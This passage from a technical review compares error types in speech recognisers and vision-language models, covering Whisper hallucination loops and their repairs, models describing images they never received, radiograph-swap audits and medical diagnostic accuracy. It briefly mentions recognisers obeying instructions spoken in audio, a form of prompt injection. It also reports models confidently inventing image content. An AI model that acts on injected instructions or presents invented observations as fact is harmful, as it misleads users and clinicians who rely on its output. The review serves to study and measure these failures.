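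The kind of error depends more clearly on the design. With 30% of the sound missing, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words that nobody had said, most of them in loops that repeated a phrase, sometimes hundreds of times. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a decoder that relies on its earlier words may give a third repetition a high probability, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Wav2Vec2 has no such feedback, and its insertions were mostly phonetic garble, strings of letters that resemble the sound but make no sense.

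Qwen3-ASR inserted only 1,353 words, few of them repetitions, although a full language model might be expected to loop and invent more than Whisper does. The researchers emphasise that Qwen3-ASR made 38 times fewer insertions than Whisper-small. It made about eight times fewer than Whisper-large-v3, which is closer to it in size.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that compression of the audio matters more than the size of the language model. Granite's connecting network compresses the sound heavily, and Granite looped nearly as a Whisper model does, although its decoder is a full language model. This explanation is plausible because a decoder that receives less detail from the sound has to rely more on its own text. But the evidence comes from comparing three families of models that also differ in training data and in their language models. A proper test would require training one recogniser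 several times and changing only the compression.

Accents gave a similar result. On 511 recordings of people with Indian accents, the WER was 17.6% for Whisper-small, 13.2% for Whisper-medium and 19.0% for Whisper-large-v3. The largest model did worst because it inserted so many words, which made up half of its errors. For example, it turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". It inserted very few words on American and Canadian accents. The five recognisers with a language model had far fewer insertions on the Indian-accented recordings. Wav2Vec2 avoided inventions but had a higher WER, 25.2%, than any of the Whisper models.

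All nine models had a higher WER for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group in Fair-Speech. Ratios between groups are a poor guide to which model works better for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR's WER was three times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers (8.5% and 2.8%), but a Black speaker would still be much better off with it than with Wav2Vec2, whose ratio was only 1.6 because it did badly for both groups (41.6% and 26.3%).

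### Detecting and repairing inventions from the inside

Whisper's internal activations often indicate a failure even when the text looks fine. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on the decoder's activations at the end of a transcript. One classifier distinguished Whisper's perfect transcripts of audiobook recordings from its worst ones with 93.4% accuracy. The test left out every transcript between those extremes, which made it easier than spotting a single wrong word. Another classifier distinguished speech from other sounds without error, even though the team had chosen sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. For Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a full language model, the transcript classifier reached only 70.2% accuracy on the same audiobook recordings.

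The team also found that a few attention heads cause most of the loops. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier vectors influence the next step. Changing the output of one of the decoder's 640 heads stopped 78% of the loops in a set of 102 difficult recordings.

Other researchers have used such findings to repair Whisper-large-v3. The table shows how often the model produced text for UrbanSound8K clips before and after each repair, and how the repair affected its WER on clearly read audiobooks. The figures before repair differ because the teams used different rules for discarding text.

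| Repair | Clips with text | WER on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off three heads per layer (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
| Retraining those heads on noise (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Retraining the whole decoder on noise (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 0.01% | 2.12% → 100% |
| Changing the encoder's activations (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
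| Changing the decoder's activations (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

Retraining the whole decoder on noise nearly eliminated hallucinations but destroyed the model's ability to transcribe speech, which is why the effect on transcription has to be reported too. Retraining only three heads seems to be the best compromise, but Wang and colleagues chose those heads by their effect on UrbanSound8K itself, so the fix may work less well on other sounds.

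Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared clips that led to invented text with clips that did not, and found the directions in which the activations of Whisper's decoder differed most. When Whisper's estimate suggests there may be no speech, their software removes the part of the activations that lies in those directions. This made Whisper discard 2.9% of the clear audiobook recordings as silence, up from almost none. A missing sentence may be as harmful as an invented one, so they suggest flagging uncertain passages for review instead of deleting them.

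Aparin and colleagues intervened in the encoder, which finishes before the decoder writes anything. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the encoder's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at a time. Adjusting ten of those features cut the hallucination rate across all their non-speech recordings from 86.88% to 27.33%. But it also raised the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings from 9% to 60%, probably because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech. Tests in English alone would have missed this.

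A simpler repair leaves Whisper unchanged and uses a voice detector, a small classifier, to remove the parts of a recording without speech before Whisper receives them. Barański and colleagues tested this on short recordings of speech with other sounds added before or after. Whisper alone inserted so many words that its WER was 104.8%. A detector called Silero reduced this to 8.0%, and also removing loops and known stock phrases from the transcript reduced it to 6.5%. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's tests, a detector cut hallucinations almost as much as their own method did, without discarding any of the audiobook speech.

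Voice detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which Silero classified only 61% of environmental sounds correctly, and a detector cannot prevent invented text in the middle of real speech. Using one still seems the best first step for anyone who uses Whisper, with the internal methods as a backup.

### Errors that a reader can notice

A wrong word that fits the sentence is much harder for a reader to notice than a loop or a string of nonsense letters, and stronger language models can do harm by producing such words. Glazer and colleagues generated 700 spoken sentences that each contained an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 22% of them and Qwen2-Audio in 36%. Since both use Whisper's encoder, the difference must come from the decoder or from Qwen2-Audio's training. The encoder also contributes,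 since disrupting parts of it with activations from white noise restored the spoken word in 85% of Whisper's errors. Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Recognisers with a full language model also have faults that CTC models lack or rarely show. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) found that these recognisers sometimes translate speech instead of transcribing it, or carry out an instruction spoken in the recording, which is prompt injection by voice. They can also leave out long passages, and a reader of the transcript has no way of noticing.

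On this evidence, CTC's errors are easier to spot, but decoders that write token by token transcribe ordinary speech better, at least in widely spoken languages. The best recognisers with a full language model get stuck repeating text less often than Whisper. They make fewer errors, but those errors are more believable, so they suit captions and meeting notes better than medical or legal records that nobody will check against the recording.

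Developers can also combine the designs. Polok and colleagues added a CTC decoder to Whisper's encoder and chose the transcript with the highest joint score:

λ · log p_CTC(text | x) + (1 − λ) · log p_Whisper(text | x)

On meeting recordings, Whisper alone had an error rate of 22.9% and the CTC decoder alone 46.5%, counting words credited to the wrong speaker or time as errors. Combining them with λ at 0.2 lowered the rate to 21.7%. An invented sentence gets a low CTC score because few frames match its letters, so even a poor CTC decoder can help reject it. However, the CTC decoder was trained on far less speech than Whisper, and on TED talks the same setting raised the WER from 5.3% to 8.5%.

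*Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026) reverses the order. CTC quickly writes a draft, and the language model checks it and writes its own transcript only if it rejects the draft. When the system accepted few drafts without a check, it was more accurate than the language model alone. When it let nearly every draft through, it ran 4.4 times as fast, but its WER was 12% higher in relative terms.

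## Vision-language models that answer without using the image

A speech recogniser with a strong language model may write a word that is likely in the sentence instead of the word the speaker said. Vision-language models can make the same kind of error with pictures. In the extreme case, they answer a question about an image without using the image.

### How the wording can replace the image

Questions about images often give away part of the answer. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is a fracture, and chest fractures are usually in the ribs. In a multiple-choice test, some wrong options may be implausible, and questions generated by the same software may share patterns that a model can learn.

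Such cues are shortcuts, like the chest drain in a radiograph, except that they are in the text. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training does little to discourage them. The best model that uses the image has a lower average training penalty than the best model that ignores it, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

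Here H measures uncertainty about the answer A, Q is the question and V is the image. The difference is the information the image adds for someone who already has the question. Suppose that 90% of one type of question have the answer Yes, and that the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image then adds only 0.33 to a model's average penalty, compared with 0.69 if half the answers were Yes. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains in training by using the image.

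Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or unrelated image, so nothing teaches the model what to do with one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it behaves as if it averaged its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) · p(image | question)

The sum runs over all possible images. This is an assumption about how models make up for a missing image, but it would explain why the images they invent tend to show disease. People mostly collect and publish medical images that show something abnormal.

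Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model uses the image. If 80 of 100 questions have the answer Yes, a model that always answers Yes scores 80%, and so does a model that examines every image and misjudges one in five. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove or change the image and check whether the answers change.

### Leading models without their images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images without telling the models. Their Phantom-0 test has 200 questions on 20 subjects, from medicine to satellite photographs, each about a missing image. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the best of late 2025. On average, these models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. The team calls this a mirage, to distinguish it from adding a false detail to a description of a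 real image.

The descriptions were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When the team asked what a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

An ordinary instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models produced fewer mirages in the companies' own chat interfaces than through an API, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment removed that advantage. The team also used this line when it asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The model named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanomas. Because the prompt included the attachment line, this experiment imitates an upload that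 fails unnoticed, not a user who forgets to attach a picture.

Asadi and colleagues then gave four leading models six standard tests, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The averages for the four models were between 70% and 80%. For three of the models and three of the tests, the team also published how many questions the models answered correctly without images. The first figure in each cell below comes from that count, and the second is the accuracy with images.

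| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

The team states that for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. By these counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the two biomedical tests, where images added 37 and 40 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores with images and the lowest without them, as one would expect of a model that relies more on images.

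Lucky guesses also raise the mirage score. Random guessing would get about 20% of five-option questions and half of yes-or-no questions right. On a yes-or-no test such as VQA-RAD, a model that scores 70% with images would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random without them.

Another experiment shows more directly how well a model can answer from the wording alone. ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest radiographs. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot receive images, on 100,000 of the collection's public questions and answers. On questions held back for testing, it scored higher than all the leading vision-language models and more than 10% higher than the average radiologist. The result shows that a high score on this test is not evidence that a model can read radiographs at all. It doesn't show whether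 models or radiologists read them better, because the radiologists had not practised on thousands of similar questions.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three tests in the table when the team added a sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. One might expect a model to do at least as well when it knows that the image is missing and that it should guess. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 was more accurate without the sentence in 23 of 30 subjects and less accurate in five.

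The researchers conclude that a model that assumes an image is present uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when it guesses openly. Familiarity with the tests may partly explain this, since Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when it was told the name of the test. Only one of the two prompts asked for a reason, which might also account for some of the drop. Whatever the cause, developers who ask models to guess to find questions that need no image will miss some of them.

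Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left about a quarter of each test, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA test to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The lower figure exaggerates the model's weakness, because the method deletes many questions that do require the image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). The method also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance. The researchers recommend using the reduced tests only to compare the models whose answers determined which questions were deleted.

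### Two possible behaviours

A model could produce a mirage in two ways. It could work out the answer from the text without considering what the picture shows, or it could form something like an internal picture and answer from that. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) calls these "textual biases" and "spurious images", and looks for signs of them in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

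Researchers reworded each question several times and asked it with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image a likely mirage if both answers agreed and used similar words, and genuine if the response without the image was that the image was missing. They then trained simple linear classifiers to tell the two apart from the model's internal activations while it had the image. Classifiers trained on matched pairs of rewordings were right up to 81% of the time on a separate set of answers. A classifier that used only the words of the answers did worse.

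The activations were easiest to classify on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions. Another model classified 98% of the likely mirages on VQA-RAD as coming from questions that a person could not answer without the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The wording of a typical question roughly tripled Ovis's probability of giving the right answer on MMMU-Pro but lowered it on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that spurious images dominate on VQA-RAD and that both behaviours are common on the other tests, which would make the activations there harder to separate.

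They present this as a hypothesis because they did not test whether altering the activations changes the behaviour. If it is right, removing clues from the wording of questions would reduce the first behaviour but not the second.

### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Removing an image doesn't show whether a model uses the image when it has one. To test that, Lotfinia and colleagues swapped one radiograph for another. They audited eight systems with openly available weights, none of them a leading commercial model. Five are vision-language models, two are language models that received only the question, and one is a classifier that received only the image. Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 1,852 were about whether a finding is present, and the rest were about whether a sentence from a report describes the radiograph.

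For the questions about findings, the test works as follows:

1. Ask the question about the original radiograph and keep the cases that the system gets right.
2. Replace the radiograph with one from another patient who has the same label for that finding. The right answer stays the same, so the system's answer should too.
3. Replace the original with one from a patient who has the opposite label. The right answer is now the reverse, so the system's answer should change.

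The team's measure, the swap specificity premium, is

share of answers that change after the opposite-label swap − share that change after the same-label swap

The measure is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, in percentage points, calculated on the replacement radiographs. A perfect system would score 100 points, and a system that ignores the image or changes its answers at random would score zero.

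| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Premium | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on RAD-DINO features | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | Unstable |
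| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
| Two language models without images | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |

(Gemma's premium differs slightly from the subtraction because it declined some questions.)

Mistral is "unstable" because its answers change about as often when they should not as when they should. It has 119 billion parameters and did worse than MedGemma, which has four billion, so size does not guarantee that a model uses the image. Each of the eight systems stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a different collection of radiographs.

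Even the systems that use the image kept roughly half of their previously correct answers when the right answer had reversed. A vision-language model could do this because it relied on the question or because it misread the new radiograph. The classifier always works from the image and still kept 40.5% of its answers, so misreading alone can produce much of this effect.

The classifier was the most accurate system on the questions about findings. It got 72.2% right and had a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. Qwen had the lowest balanced accuracy of the systems that use the image, at 62.3%. MedGemma-27B-text, one of the two language models without images, had a balanced accuracy of 49.4%, which is no better than chance.

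This difference does not show up in plain accuracy. On all 2,548 questions, MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3%, higher than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%), both of which had the radiographs. On a subset of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% and beat Gemma by 4.5 points because it nearly always answers Yes. On the questions that require the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B-text's.

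### Hiding the disease

Radiologists had marked where each finding is in the subset of 452, so the researchers could also test whether the systems use the right part of the image. They blacked out the marked region and, separately, a region of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position in the other half of the chest.

| System | Correct answers that changed, marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
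|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Hiding the disease changed more answers than hiding something else, but most answers stayed the same. The classifier was the least affected, although it had responded best to the swaps. It may use signs outside the marked region, including shortcuts. It may also tend to answer Yes when the evidence is missing, which would leave its answers unchanged here because the finding was present in every case.

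Lotfinia and colleagues found that the model's confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on the marked region than for other correct answers, so a user could not have used confidence to tell the two apart.

### Meaningless images and missing ones

When the team replaced every radiograph with the same picture of random noise, the classifier answered Yes to 76.6% of the questions about findings, which supports the idea that it leans towards Yes. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma, the three vision-language models that use the image, never answered Yes, and Gemma often declined to answer.

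The figure of 76.6% is less informative than it looks because it depends on how many questions the team asked about each finding. The classifier has a separate output for each finding and always received the same noise image, so it gave the same answer to every question about the same finding. A different noise image might produce a different percentage. As with the teapot, the classifier has no output for an unusable image, but a separate detector for unfamiliar images would probably reject pure noise easily.

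When the vision-language models answered, they still made an error, though a less alarming one. "No pneumothorax" is false reassurance if the file is corrupt and the patient has one. Qwen and MedGemma were also less cautious when they received no image at all. Of the questions about findings that each model answered, Qwen said Yes to 30.5% and MedGemma to 8.1%, while Gemma declined every such question.

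### Findings invented on normal radiographs

A model can also report things that are not in the image, even when it has the right one. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, gave six models 856 chest radiographs from an American hospital, 153 of which had no positive finding. For each radiograph, they asked for a description, a yes-or-no answer about one finding, and a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that might explain the image. Software compared the conditions mentioned in each answer with labels taken from the original report. The table shows how often the software found that an answer included a condition that was not in the report or left out one that was.

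| Model | Type | Normal radiographs | All radiographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Commercial | 89.1% | 71.2% |
| InternVL2 | Small, open | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Small, open | 69.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Commercial | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | Small, open | 43.4% | 82.3% |
| BiomedCLIP | Matches images to labels, writes no text | 7.6% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.1 was among the leading models of late 2025, while the three small open models were already behind. The rates for all five models that write text are inflated, because a differential diagnosis is supposed to mention conditions that may be absent. Between 96.5% and 98.8% of the differential diagnoses counted as errors. If the share was similar for normal radiographs, the request for a differential diagnosis would alone account for about 32 of GPT-5.1's 54 points.

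BiomedCLIP works much like a classifier here, reporting a finding only if its similarity score reaches 0.5. It rarely reported false findings on normal radiographs, but its error rate was 81.1% on radiographs with exactly one finding. Most of its errors were missed findings, whereas GPT-5.1 reported about three false findings for every real one it missed.

Across all six models, the most frequently invented findings were lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, which are all common. The models missed a pneumothorax 71.2% of the time and a fracture 75.0% of the time, but only 21 radiographs showed a pneumothorax and 18 a fracture. This pattern would be expected if the models relied on how often each condition appears in their training text. However, some of the rare findings are also hard to see, so a model that used every image but perceived it poorly would make similar errors.

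Accuracy can also mislead on the yes-or-no questions. The right answer was Yes for 79% of them, so a program that always answered Yes would be wrong about 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rate of the six models, 20.8%, but its balanced accuracy was only 52.7% because it nearly always answered Yes. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate, 29.8%, but the best balanced accuracy, 74.2%.

### Length as a warning sign

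Wang and Li also found that answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, while those without errors averaged 402. Length alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.782, and the AUROC was above 0.88 for three of the models. Flagging every answer longer than 745 characters would catch 68.7% of the answers with errors and wrongly flag 10.7% of those without errors.

Much of this is due to the kind of question, because yes-or-no answers are short and usually right, while differential diagnoses are long and almost always counted as wrong. When each kind of question is considered separately, the AUROC was 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449, slightly worse than chance, for yes-or-no answers. Length is also a poor way to compare models. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest answers but did not have the highest error rate, and BiomedCLIP's answers were very short and often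 incomplete.

A check that takes more computation can identify the doubtful phrase. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, split a report into separate claims, find the part of the image that each claim seems to refer to, alter that part, and ask the model for a new report. If the new report repeats a claim whose supposed evidence has been removed, the model may not have based that claim on the image. The method also measures how well each claim fits the image before and after the change, because the new report may also repeat a true statement such as "no effusion".

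### Driving questions

Self-driving cars commonly face damaged or missing images because of rain, glare and faulty cameras. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests 12 open and commercial models in 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of damage, and no image. It has 20,498 questions about what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do.

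The models scored about as well without images as with clean ones. One reason is that "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behaviour in the source dataset, so a model could do well by always choosing it. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers in DriveBench, but they found that the usual scoring methods, including grading by another language model, gave high marks to plausible answers with no basis in the image. The models could recognise damage to an image, but they mentioned it only when asked about it.

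The commercial models in DriveBench, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the newer driving tests cover only small open models. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of at most ten billion parameters each on images with added glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions. Accuracy barely changed on questions from French driving-theory tests. But on questions about the number, type and position of objects, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5% and that of Gemma4-E4B from 38.0% to 29.8%.

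A fall of this kind is partly reassuring, because a model that ignored the image would have lost no accuracy. Stable accuracy is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model copes well with damaged images or that it never used the image. DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained specifically for driving questions, scored slightly higher on damaged images than on clean ones, which suggests that it gets little information from the images. Qwen's calibration also worsened under glare. Its ECE rose from 49.5% to 63.4%, so its confidence did not fall in line with its accuracy.

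*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) paired photographs of roads in clear weather with versions of the same scenes in fog, rain and snow. On average, six models with two to eight billion parameters changed their answers in 29% of the pairs (range 13% to 39%). The ideal figure is unknown, since rain should change the answer to a question about headlights but not to one about whether a pedestrian is present. In examples that the team examined without images, models often gave confident driving advice instead of saying that no image was provided.

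The clearest driving test, DriveAnswer, fixes in advance when a model should decline to answer (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026, *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*). It poses the same question twice, once with all the camera images needed to answer it and once with some of the evidence missing. Five small open models still answered in 30% to 71% of the cases without enough evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% of the motion questions correctly when it had the evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it on only 1.1% of the motion questions.

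### Training models to decline

Two of these teams tried to correct the behaviour by adding examples in which the right response is to decline, which ordinary training lacks. Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of questions with and without sufficient evidence. Unsupported answers fell from 30.4% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 50.7% to 1.7% for Qwen, and both models also became more accurate on questions with sufficient evidence. The test used new scenes but the same kinds of question, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds.

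Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image, or a wrong image of either the same kind or another kind. Before training, the models gave mirage answers to 45–88% of the questions with a blank or wrong image, and afterwards to 3–18%. Blank images no longer caused mirages. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest radiograph, which is also the mistake a hospital is most likely to overlook.

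The models also learned to decline some questions they should have answered. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in random seed, the model wrongly rejected between 3.5% and 25% of valid images.

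## Diagnostic accuracy of image classifiers and multimodal models compared

A vision-language model can use the right image and still misread it. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving the model and a classifier the same patients' images and comparing their answers with a known diagnosis. Medical papers usually call vision-language models multimodal because they accept both images and text.

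### A thousand children's wrists

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on the wrist radiographs of 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. One was Inception v3, an image classifier design from 2015, which the researchers had trained on radiographs of other children from the same public collection. The other three were vision-language models from 2024, tested zero-shot, with a standard instruction and no examples.

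Children's wrist radiographs are hard to read. Growth plates, which are strips of cartilage in the bones, look like dark gaps and can resemble fractures. In addition, 79% of the fractures were buckle fractures, in which the bone bulges slightly instead of breaking through.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 74.8% | 89.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 14.4% | 49.9% |
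| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 70.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.2% | 69.0% | 54.6% |

GPT-4o had the highest sensitivity, but only because it usually answered Yes. It reported a fracture in 427 of the 500 children with a fracture and 428 of the 500 without. Claude's answers were just as uninformative. It reported a fracture in 145 of the children with a fracture and 150 of those without. Gemini did slightly better than chance.

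Inception v3 had an AUROC of 0.905, and four more copies trained with different random seeds performed about as well. Inception v3 found 95.6% of the displaced or complete fractures, which are easier to see, and 71.7% of the buckle fractures. Claude found only 24.4% of the displaced or complete fractures, so its misses can't be explained by the fractures being hard to see.

The team also asked the vision-language models to draw a box around each fracture. The usual score for this is the area shared by the model's box and the expert's box, divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The three models averaged between 0.02 and 0.09, and at most 0.6% of the images with a fracture reached 0.5, the standard threshold for a match.

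The models' stated confidence was useless too. Gemini rated its confidence at 90 out of 100 for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 56 when it was right and 65 when it was wrong. When the researchers combined the answers and confidence figures into a continuous score, its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all three models.

### What a positive result means at 20% prevalence

Half the children in the test had a fracture, which made the systems easy to compare but does not reflect an ordinary emergency department. If 20% of children who get a wrist radiograph have a fracture, 200 of every 1,000 have one and 800 do not. This example assumes that each system keeps the sensitivity and specificity it had in the test.

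| System | Fractures found | False alarms | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 150 | 85 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 171 | 685 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 240 | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 248 | 24% |

If the chance of a fracture were 20% before the radiograph, it would stay at about 20% whether GPT-4o's answer was positive or negative. A positive answer from Inception v3 would raise it to 64%, and a negative one would lower it to about 7%.

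The general rule is easiest to write in odds, where a 20% chance is 1 to 4:

odds after a positive = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For Inception v3 the multiplier is 0.748 / 0.106, or about 7, and for GPT-4o it is 0.854 / 0.856, or about 1. In the balanced test, 88% of Inception v3's positives were correct, but even for this better system the share would be lower in practice, where the condition is less common.

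### An unequal comparison

Only Inception v3 had been trained for the task, on images from the same collection as the test images. The team also set its threshold to balance sensitivity and specificity, while the vision-language models had one fixed prompt and no tuning. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge this, note that outside researchers could not retrain these commercial models on radiographs at a large scale, and limit their conclusions to the models as sold. The study therefore shows that a classifier trained for the task was a much better choice than a general 2024 model that was not, but it cannot establish whether the difference came from the architecture or the training.

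Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the same models, did far better in a study in Rome. *Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology* (Benelli, Labianca and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 182 radiographs of children's arms and legs. The model found 90.2% of the 112 fractures and correctly cleared 87.1% of the 70 children without fractures. At a prevalence of 20%, 64% of its positive results would be correct, the same share as for Inception v3 in the wrist study.

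The Rome cases were easier. The team left out doubtful cases and poor images, and 37% of the fractures were displaced. A researcher also used a phone to photograph each radiograph on a monitor, after centring the relevant part. Benelli and colleagues suggest that this helped the model by removing distracting detail.

They also attribute much of the difference to the larger share of displaced fractures, but that explains only a small part of it. Gemini found all 41 displaced fractures in Rome but only 55.6% of the displaced or complete ones in the wrist study. It also found 84.5% of the non-displaced fractures in Rome, more than twice its overall rate in the wrist study. The exclusion of doubtful cases, the centring and the different body parts are more likely causes, though neither study tested them separately. The Rome team also used Google's phone app, where the model may have changed,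 so the two studies may not have tested the same system.

In all nine false alarms in Rome, Gemini mistook a growth plate for a fracture. A model that makes this mistake would be less accurate in a clinic for young children than its average accuracy across all ages.

### Newer models on fractures, tissue and mammograms

In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of a forearm bone. In March 2026, they showed each model 50 cases, five times per case.

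| Model | Fractures found, average | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 98–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.2% | 92–96% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 72.0% | 64–76% |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 46.0% | 30–74% |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.6% | 32–52% |

The test included no normal wrists, so it can't measure specificity, and a program that always answered Yes would have scored 100%. The high scores of Gemini and Claude could reflect excellent perception or a habit of answering Yes, like GPT-4o's. The test still shows how much scores can vary between runs. Someone who tested ERNIE 5.0 only once could have concluded that it finds 30% of fractures or that it finds 74%.

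The same experiment also asked whether the fracture extended into the joint and whether it was displaced, and the right answer to each question was sometimes No. Surgeons need both facts to choose a treatment. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 62% on either question. All five models scored between 51.6% and 55.6% on the joint question, while Claude had the best score on displacement, at 70.4%. Repeating the joint question would not have exposed Claude's errors, because Claude gave much the same answers in every run.

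Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on a test that included negative cases. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, gave six models 58 microscope images of breast tissue, 26 of them malignant. Gemini was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 83.8% for ChatGPT 5.3 and 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The majority of Grok 4.2's five answers was "malignant" for every image. Classifiers that earlier researchers had trained for the task reached at most 96.7%, so Gemini apparently beat them all without special training.

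That result should be interpreted with caution because the images have been public since 2008, and Gemini may have been trained on them and their labels. The distal radius radiographs also came from a public teaching website. A test on new images from a hospital's own files would rule out prior exposure.

*Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 mammography examinations from Saudi Arabia that had led to a biopsy. The biopsies found cancer in 61.

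| Reader | Cancers flagged (of 61) | Benign cases cleared (of 39) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 (95.1%) | 4 (10.3%) | 62% |
| Radiologists' original reports | 50 (82.0%) | 22 (56.4%) | 72% |

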